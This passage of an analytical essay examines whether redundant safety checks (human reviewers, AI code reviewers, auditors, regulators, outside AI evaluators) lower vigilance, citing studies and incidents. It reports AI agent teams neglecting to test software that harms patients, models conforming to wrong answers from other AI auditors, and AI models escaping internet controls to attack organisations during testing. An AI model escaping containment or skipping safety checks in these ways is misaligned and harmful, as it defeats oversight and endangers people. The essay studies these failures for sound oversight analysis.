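Reason knew that defences could lower safety. His book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) has a chapter called "Dangerous Defences", and in his model one bad management decision can create latent conditions that open holes in several slices at once. Leveson is therefore too harsh in equating his model with a row of dominoes. In 2006 Reason, Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès reviewed the model for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and defended it mainly as a way of explaining how well-defended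 systems break down. Justin Larouzée and Jean-Christophe Le Coze defended it more broadly in *Good and bad reasons* (2020), arguing that many critics respond to the simple picture and neglect the work behind it.

These replies are fair to Reason, who warned about the problem in writing, but they don't help someone who has only the Swiss cheese diagram and wants to know whether to add a slice. The diagram gives no way to estimate how large the problem is. Leveson's STAMP describes the problem better, because analysts using it examine what each controller believes about the others, but it gives no way to estimate its size either.

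### Putting a number on the second checker

Since the early 1980s, many risk analysts have quantified a related problem with THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP assumes that when one person fails, the next may be more likely to fail too.

Let *k* be the chance that the second person fails when the first has no influence on her. The analyst chooses a level of dependence by considering, for example, how close together the two tasks are in time and place. After a first failure, the second person's chance of failing becomes

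- (1 + 19*k*)/20 at low dependence
- (1 + 6*k*)/7 at moderate dependence
- (1 + *k*)/2 at high dependence

With no dependence it stays at *k*, and with complete dependence it is 1. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five cases follow one formula,

*a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

where *a* is the degree of dependence. It is 5 per cent at the low level, about 14 at the moderate level and 50 at the high one.

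Suppose two checkers would each miss 1 per cent of faults on their own. The first three columns of the table apply THERP's formulas to them. The last column goes beyond THERP. It gives the miss rate above which the pair would do worse than one careful checker, assuming that knowing about each other makes both equally careless.

| Dependence | Second misses after a first miss | Both miss | Pair is worse than one careful checker if each misses more than |
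|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Low | 6% | 0.06% | 8% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.15% | 5.3% |
| High | 50.5% | 0.51% | 2% |
| Complete | 100% | 1% | 1% |

Even low dependence makes it about six times as likely that both checkers miss an error as it would be if they were independent. But however much dependence the analyst assumes, THERP's formulas cannot show that adding the second checker does harm, because they leave the first checker's miss rate unchanged.

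The last column shows how much this omission could matter. At high dependence, the pair is worse than one person once each checker's miss rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. In the Berlin experiments of 2018, people with partners found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. A checker who normally catches 99 per cent and slackened by that much would miss about 26 per cent, well past every threshold in the table. Trained inspectors may slacken much less than the students in Berlin, who were doing several tasks at once, but at these low miss rates even a little slackening can make the pair worse than one person.

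A checker may relax because a colleague will check the work afterwards. An analyst could allow for this by raising the first checker's miss rate, as analysts already do for stress or poor training. The usual methods don't prompt them to, because they cover only how an earlier failure affects later actions. The same is true of a newer model of dependence that the NRC published in 2021.

The weights are also doubtful. Yang and Park point out that the weights never had a documented basis and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park's early estimates, from students running a simulated nuclear plant, put the degree of dependence between 20 and 100 per cent. These estimates don't show that the old weights are too low, because each of the eight they print comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and from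 a pair of actions where at least one student got both wrong, which pushes the figure up. They also studied successive actions by the same operator, so their figures are weak evidence about a second person checking the first.

### Which layers are most exposed?

Physical barriers are the least exposed to behavioural coupling. A reactor's containment building doesn't get weaker because the local authorities have an evacuation plan. People decide how strong to make the building and how often to test it, and they may cut back if they trust the other levels. But that happens more slowly than a lapse of attention, and inspectors can measure a wall more easily than they can measure how carefully someone did a check.

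Checks that use different methods are somewhat more exposed, because people still have to carry them out. Downer describes US Navy navigators who work out a ship's position from satellite data and also from its bearing to known landmarks. If one navigator takes a careless bearing, the two positions may disagree and reveal the lapse. The leak test at Eastern was also a different kind of check, because it didn't depend on anyone's belief about who had fitted the seals. It missed the error because nobody had told the mechanics how long to run the engines, and the NTSB thought that a properly defined test would have caught it.

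Diffusion of responsibility is most likely among people who review the same thing for the same faults, because one reviewer's work can substitute for another's and a careless review is hard to tell from a careful one. Nuclear safety doctrine gives little support for treating such reviewers as separate levels of defence. The four checks at Minot all relied on a torch and the same small windows, so by the IAEA's standard they were one safeguard repeated four times rather than defence in depth.

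## What happens when people and automated checks both review AI output?

Companies that use AI to write software often review its work in layers, each of which gives someone a reason to be less careful. The model tests its own code, a second AI program comments on the change, a person approves or rejects it, and monitoring software checks for problems after release.

| Layer | Who might rely on it | What they might do less of |
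|---|---|---|
| The model's own tests | The automated reviewer and the human approver | Looking for faults the tests don't cover |
| Automated reviewer | The human approver | Reading lines that the software didn't flag |
| Human approver | The developer who asked the AI for the code | Reading the code before submitting it |
| Monitoring after release | Everyone involved before release | Holding back a doubtful change, since the team can undo it later |

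Many AI-written changes skip some of these layers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 61 per cent had no recorded review. Of the rest, AI tools alone reviewed 59 per cent, people alone 10 per cent, and both together 31 per cent. Overall, a person reviewed about one change in six.

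In projects that had both AI-written and human-written changes, people reviewed about 30 per cent of the AI-written ones and 31 per cent of the human-written ones, so they don't appear to neglect AI-written code in particular. But about a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2 per cent on human-written changes.

Some proposals make the human check depend on the automated one. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) recommends that the code's author work through an AI reviewer's suggestions until there are no more, and that one person then decide whether anyone else needs to review the code. An early mistake can also mislead later tools and reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI tool links a change to the wrong problem report. If the change's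 author doesn't notice, other tools will summarise the change wrongly and choose human reviewers with the wrong expertise.

### Over-trust, loafing and shared errors

A fault can get past both a machine and a person for several reasons. The person may have trusted the machine too much, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this includes following wrong advice and missing problems that the machine didn't point out. The person may instead have tried less hard because the machine shared the job. This is social loafing, and it may happen even when someone knows exactly how often the machine errs. The person might also have missed the fault when working alone.

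Over-trust and loafing could each make two checks worse than one, but shared blind spots alone could not. Telling the reviewer the automated check's true error rate should reduce over-trust, but it may not reduce loafing.

### The robot inspector in Berlin

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Twenty-two worked alone. The other 20 believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects in red, though the inspection was staged. The marks showed every defect for the first three-quarters of the session but left out five of the 24 defects in the last quarter.

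People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered about the same share of each picture and searched for about as long. The researchers think that people with the robot searched as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an employer who measured only search time would not have detected the drop in attention.

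The result is fairly fragile. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. An earlier experiment, in which people filled gift bags alongside a robot, found no loss of performance.

Human-robot teams found more defects than people working alone, even though people paid less attention when they worked with the robot. In the last quarter, the robot marked 19 defects and people added 3.3, for about 93 per cent of the total, while people working alone found about 80 per cent. If people with the robot had been as careful as those working alone, their teams would have found about 97 per cent. The loss of attention therefore removed roughly a quarter of the benefit.

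It is hard to say whether this was loafing. The participants had seen the robot get 72 defects right in a row, so they had good reason to trust it. They had also gone about an hour without finding a defect of their own, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. A human partner with the same perfect record might have had the same effect.

### Do people read AI-written code less carefully?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed AI-written changes on GitHub over about seven months in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between people's earliest and latest reviews. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over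 a similar period, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the rise for AI-written changes.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the code would have approved more of it while inspecting it just as closely. But they measured inspection mainly by counting comments, and better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The AI tools received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code improved, so the reviewers may have become less careful or may have had good reason to comment less.

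Reviewers may also have had too much to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI research projects from early 2024 to mid-2026. By the end of that period, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, while people reviewed a smaller share of changes and commented less per line. Review declined for changes with and without signs of AI use, which suggests the cause was a shortage of time more than trust in AI code specifically.

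Some reviewers say AI output makes them more cautious. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they trusted AI-written changes less at first than human-written ones. A reviewer quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) used to skim routine code and new tests but now gave them "maximum scrutiny". But people may not behave as they report. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers labelled passages of code as AI-generated for some reviewers and not for others. The label made reviewers take longer but did not change their scrutiny.

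Working with human teammates might also make people less likely to check AI output. According to *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), students on a programming course became less likely to verify AI output when they began working in teams, and remained so as the teams settled in. But the team assignments differed from the earlier individual ones, which might explain the change.

To detect loafing, researchers need to compare people who know software has already reviewed the code with people who know it hasn't. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) comes close to this comparison. The average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after an AI review tool was introduced, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

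### Starting from the machine's list

In a controlled experiment, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*) asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted faults, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4, a model now well out of date. GPT-4's reviews identified 42 per cent of the planted faults on average. Developers reported a median of 50 per cent of the faults whether they started from these reviews or from scratch.

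If a person catches 50 per cent of faults, a machine catches 42 per cent, and each misses faults independently of the other, together they would catch 71 per cent. The developers may have fallen short of this because they stopped looking beyond GPT-4's list. But if GPT-4 found only faults that the developers would have found anyway, the total would have stayed at 50 per cent even if they had searched as hard as they would have alone.

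The developers' comments suggest that starting from GPT-4's reviews changed their behaviour. Those working from scratch commented on 484 different lines in total, while those given GPT-4's reviews commented on 371, mostly lines GPT-4 had flagged. They don't seem to have made less effort, since their reviews took an average of 56 minutes, compared with 42 from scratch, though this difference was not statistically significant. They appear to have spent that effort checking GPT-4's comments instead of searching for other faults. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people the automated review only after they have finished their own.

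### When checking less is reasonable

People may also check less because it makes sense to. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who decides how many minutes, *V*, to spend checking an AI draft. If finding a fault takes *κ* minutes on average, she misses it with probability e^(−*V*/*κ*). A fault costs *R* minutes to repair if she finds it and *c* minutes to deal with later if she doesn't. She does best to keep checking until the share of drafts with an undetected fault has fallen to

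*κ*/(*c* − *R*)

The AI's error rate does not appear in this formula. Suppose a fault takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 10 hours to deal with if missed. Then 0.85 per cent of drafts still contain a fault after her review, whether 10 or 30 per cent had one to begin with. A more accurate AI saves her time but does not make the results safer until its own error rate falls below 0.85 per cent, when she stops checking.

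Placing an automated reviewer before the human reviewer has a similar effect. Fewer of the drafts that reach her are faulty, so she spends less time checking each draft. If the software removes mainly the faults that are easy to find, more faults can get through than before. Suppose 27 drafts in 100 contain a fault that takes her 5 minutes to find on average, and another 3 contain one that takes 10 minutes. With the same costs, she checks each draft for about 19 minutes, and 1.1 per cent of drafts get through with a fault. If software first removes all the easy faults, she checks each draft for about 6 minutes, and 1.7 per cent get through with a fault.

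In this case, an extra safeguard lowers safety even though nobody has loafed or trusted the machine too much. The reviewer is better off by her own accounting, because the minutes she saves are worth more to her than avoiding the extra faults. Whether other people are better off depends on whether *c* includes the harm to them.

Lijo also tested over-trust, using an AI model as the reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked 40 short briefs with nine financial figures each, and could look up the correct figures. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and a missed error as ten hours. Thirty per cent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. No errors got through when Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate. When Lijo instead gave the rate as 3 per cent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the briefs, and 22.5 per cent of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

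That was a sensible response to false information. At an error rate of 3 per cent, checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, while checking none would lose an average of 18 minutes to errors. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Warning the reviewer to treat the drafter's stated record as unverified barely helped, and 17.5 per cent of briefs still went out with an error. The experiment tested only one model, and it is weak evidence about people, who seldom have these trade-offs written out for them.

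### One radiologist instead of two

Over-trust can also do harm in medicine. *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review which found that wrong advice from clinical software leads people into errors, and that the effort they put into verifying it matters. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, is more encouraging.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women that compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, with AI-supported screening, in which usually only one did. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, for half of the women, AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted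 suspicious areas.

The trial's main measure was how many women had a cancer that screening did not detect and that appeared before the next round. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The difference could be chance, but the trial needed to show only that screening with AI was no worse. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that it reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

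Most women in the AI group therefore went without a second radiologist's reading, with no measurable harm. The AI served as the second check, and it directed the remaining second readings to the scans most likely to show cancer, so the result doesn't show that the second radiologist had been making the first less careful. The trial does suggest that any over-trust in the AI was too weak to cancel its benefits.

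### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model won't get bored, as a person might, but it may miss the same things as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random guessing would produce 33 per cent. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

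Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the second model from a different company may therefore help less than one would hope, and may help even less as models improve.

A second model that checks by answering the question itself approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so the share of errors it lets through can be well below the 60 per cent figure. Suppose it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong. If 60 per cent of those wrong answers match the first model's, it approves 30 per cent of the first model's errors and catches the other 70 per cent. If its wrong answers were random, it would approve only about 17 per cent. Shared mistakes nearly double the number of errors approved, but the second model is still useful.

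*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that AI models' errors also overlap heavily in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. The human figures come from separate research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

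### Do AI agents check less in a team?

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams of AI agents, each with a manager and eight coders. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

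With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, software built by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. With the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other four models.

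On the sepsis task, Mythos teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, though the link was much weaker on the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

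Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, but much of it looks more like a coverage gap. The manager gave each coder one part of the software, so a coder who ignored the whole was arguably following instructions, whereas a single agent had the whole job. The evidence about the agents' behaviour is also weaker because another AI model judged it from the transcripts and already had the outcome of each run. The model had to quote evidence, but the outcome may still have influenced its judgements.

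Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that other AI auditors agreed on a wrong answer. With two such auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of programming problems fell from 100 to 23 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not go along with them. Despite the paper's title, this seems closer to conformity than to loafing. In one condition where accuracy was 23 per cent, the model's reasoning was valid 68 per cent of the time, so it had often done the work but still gave the others' answer.

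No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether an AI agent does fewer checks when told that another agent will check the same work. Such a test would need an otherwise identical comparison group that isn't told this, because agents can skip checks even when they have nobody to rely on. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), only one of eight AI research agents independently reproduced its main results when the rules did not require it, while all eight did when the rules required it.

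### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires human checks on remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

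The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the Council of the EU approved amendments that June, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Joinble's *EU Digital Omnibus* reports a 16-month delay for biometric identification systems, which moves the start to December 2027.

The word "separately" suggests that each person should reach their own conclusion. But the article doesn't forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer, or specify what evidence each must examine. Recital 73, which helps to interpret the Act but is not binding, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It adds that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient. Two officers might satisfy this by glancing at the same pair of photographs and each pressing a button. In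 the children's hospital study, nurses completed most of their required double-checks, but almost none were independent.

Even officers who never confer start from the same machine suggestion. A false match will often be someone who resembles the wanted person, so a face the software matched wrongly may mislead both officers too. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, but it has no similar provision about one officer relying on the other. Technical standards could still fill this gap, for instance by requiring the system to hide the first officer's answer from the second. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that difficulties with these standards were one reason for the delay.

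## Do AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators rely on one another?

When a company, an outside evaluator and a regulator all oversee one product, the later ones often work from documents that the earlier ones wrote, whereas two officers who confirm a face match both look at the same photographs. Relying on those documents can be sensible, since no regulator could repeat every test, but an early mistake may then get past all three.

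### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX jets crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of the checking on its behalf. US law allows this because the FAA has too few specialists to examine a whole airliner. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

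That year Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. According to the inspector general, the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed did not. This was a coverage gap within the regulator, much like the ones at Milstar.

Foreign regulators mostly relied on the FAA. Under agreements with the United States, they examine selected features of an American aircraft and accept the FAA's findings on the rest. In October 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. This means that foreign regulators who relied on the FAA's judgement were also relying on Boeing's.

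By the earlier algebra, a foreign approval that repeats the FAA's verdict adds nothing but does no harm. Foreign approvals would have done harm if the FAA had looked less closely because it expected Europe or Canada to look too, but the main inquiries did not report that this happened. The FAA did deliberately rely on Boeing. Its engineers might have missed the flaw anyway, but they would have been more likely to find it if they had known how strong MCAS had become.

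Having several regulators helped after the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. The European regulator then reviewed Boeing's changes itself before letting the aircraft fly again.

### Two auditors and one opinion

Company auditing offers more cases to compare, because some countries have required two firms to sign a single opinion on a company's accounts. France has required this since the 1960s, and each firm there reviews the other's share of the work. Denmark dropped its requirement in 2005.

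Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, model joint audits and find that a large firm paired with a small one can produce a worse audit than a large firm working alone. One reason is behavioural coupling, because each firm is tempted to rely on the other's effort. The other is that some of the work moves to a firm that is less good at it, which would lower quality even if both firms worked as hard as they could.

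The evidence from real audits is mixed. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) studied Denmark's change and found that joint audits had cost more, with no detectable difference in quality. In Sweden, where joint audits were voluntary, Zerni and colleagues (2012) found that companies that chose them had better-quality accounts. But those companies may have been more careful to begin with, like the nurses who chose to ask for a double-check.

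Both studies measure audit quality from the published accounts, for example by how far profits depend on accounting estimates instead of cash. Neither measured how hard the auditors worked, so the Danish result could mean that free riding cancelled the benefit of a second firm, or that the second firm had little left to find.

### When several agencies could act

The law professor William Buzbee described a different problem in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). If several agencies could deal with an issue and none has to, all of them may leave it alone. An agency that steps in pays for the work and makes enemies, but shares any credit with the others. Campaigners also struggle to know which agency to press.

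When agencies with overlapping powers each wait for another to act, the problem is closer to Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma than to a coverage gap, because every agency may know that nobody is acting. This is hard to prove in a particular case, since an agency may also do nothing because it lacks money or thinks the problem is minor. Overlapping powers can also help, as they did when other regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did.

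### What outside evaluators get to see

AI developers publish "system cards" that describe how they tested a new model, often with outside help. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5 for scheming, deception, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. It says these supplement its own evaluations. For GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also tested that model before release.

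Testers have sometimes had to hurry. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for o1, an earlier model. METR warned at the time that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough alone to manage the risks.

Access has since improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI. No company had a right to approve the report, but each could remove its own non-public information or withdraw without anyone being told.

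METR said the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR needs good relations with the companies and admits that this influenced its judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The evaluator holds back to protect its access and would have the same motive if it were the only evaluator, so this isn't social loafing.

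In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, but METR was free to disclose the removal.

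OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

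The difference between reading a company's report and seeing its evidence can be large. Suppose a developer misses 10 per cent of serious problems, and 80 per cent of those leave no trace in its report. An outsider who reads the report perfectly still lets 8 per cent through. If the developer became slightly less careful because it expected an outside review, and its own catch rate fell from 90 per cent to below 87.5, the two together would do worse than the developer had done alone. If the outsider also saw enough raw evidence to halve the untraceable share to 40 per cent, the developer's catch rate would have to fall below 75 per cent before the review did harm. (The figures are invented.)

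### What regulators have to check

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, but the Act doesn't oblige it to test every model. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. They also bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

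California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, state to what extent outside evaluators took part, and report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It doesn't require an outside audit or state testing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. They say it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

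The same companies write much of what regulators in California and the EU read. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers both California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly treat such company-written frameworks as a way of holding companies to account. Using one document for both saves work, but if it omits a risk, neither California nor EU regulators will learn about that risk from it.

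OpenAI's internal reviews could supply better material. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out three stages: research in a closed environment, use by staff, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that an internal advisory group can check decisions at each stage and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the group. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release.

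*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could use a safety case to decide whether to release a system, and regulators could use the same one to judge compliance. A regulator could then see the company's reasoning as well as its conclusion. But reading an argument is a weaker check than looking for hazards the argument leaves out. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

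The table shows how AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators relied on one another as of early December 2026. Reliance is marked "documented" if a law or one of the organisations states it or the limit that leads to it, and "inferred" if it follows from how the work is divided.

| Body | What it checks | What it takes on trust | From whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own models and safeguards | Some specialist findings, for example on deception | Outside evaluators | Inferred |
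| METR, reviewing Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment | The reasoning in the report | The facts in the report | Anthropic | Documented |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Agreed parts of its models, training and monitoring | Matters outside the agreed scope | OpenAI | Documented |
| EU AI Office | Reports and answers to its questions, and models if it chooses | Most test results | Developers and their evaluators | Documented |
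| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | Test results, and that companies report what they should | Developers | Documented |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, through its own tests | That the version it receives matches the one in use | Developers | Inferred |
| US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA | Nothing, under their voluntary guidance on incidents | That companies follow the guidance | Developers | Documented |

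### Who acted after the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so outside pre-release tests would not have covered it. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

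Several public bodies had some interest in the OpenAI incident, but none had a clear duty to investigate it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. In October three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which advises companies to notify the government of incidents, but all ten of its practices are voluntary.

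This looks much like Buzbee's regulatory commons, except that the European Commission did act. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the office judged them insufficient. The office asked about the other checkers as well as the models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said its first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

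The Commission may not have the power to go much further. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

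OpenAI voluntarily brought in outsiders. It investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote their own reports. GovAI thinks these investigations produced useful lessons but were too limited to answer some important questions.

### Has anyone checked less because of the others?

Most of the documented reliance is for information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes say they based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. A second reviewer working under these conditions may add little, but a first reviewer who never learns of the second review has no reason to be less careful because of it.

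METR could be a common cause of failure, because several companies and governments may share any blind spot in its methods. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, has a partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. METR is funded by donations and doesn't charge the companies it assesses, although they give it free access to their models.

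In 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that many people working on AI safety wrongly believed METR had standing access to models before release. Mistakes like this about who is checking can lead to gaps in coverage, but nobody has shown that a company or regulator skipped a test because of this one.

No published evidence shows that an AI developer tests less because METR will test too, or that a regulator looks less closely because an evaluator has already looked. Both effects are plausible, given the experiments on individuals. But a developer has a reason to test more before an outsider arrives, since it would rather find an embarrassing fault itself. A company whose engineers work with an embedded assessor may be more like the Berlin participants who expected feedback on their own performance than like those who shared an anonymous result.

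### Faults that outsiders found

The case for having several overseers is partly that outsiders have already found problems. METR reports that in early 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee given the same time might also have found them, but evidently nobody there had.

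Outsiders can also disagree with a company about what its evidence means. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

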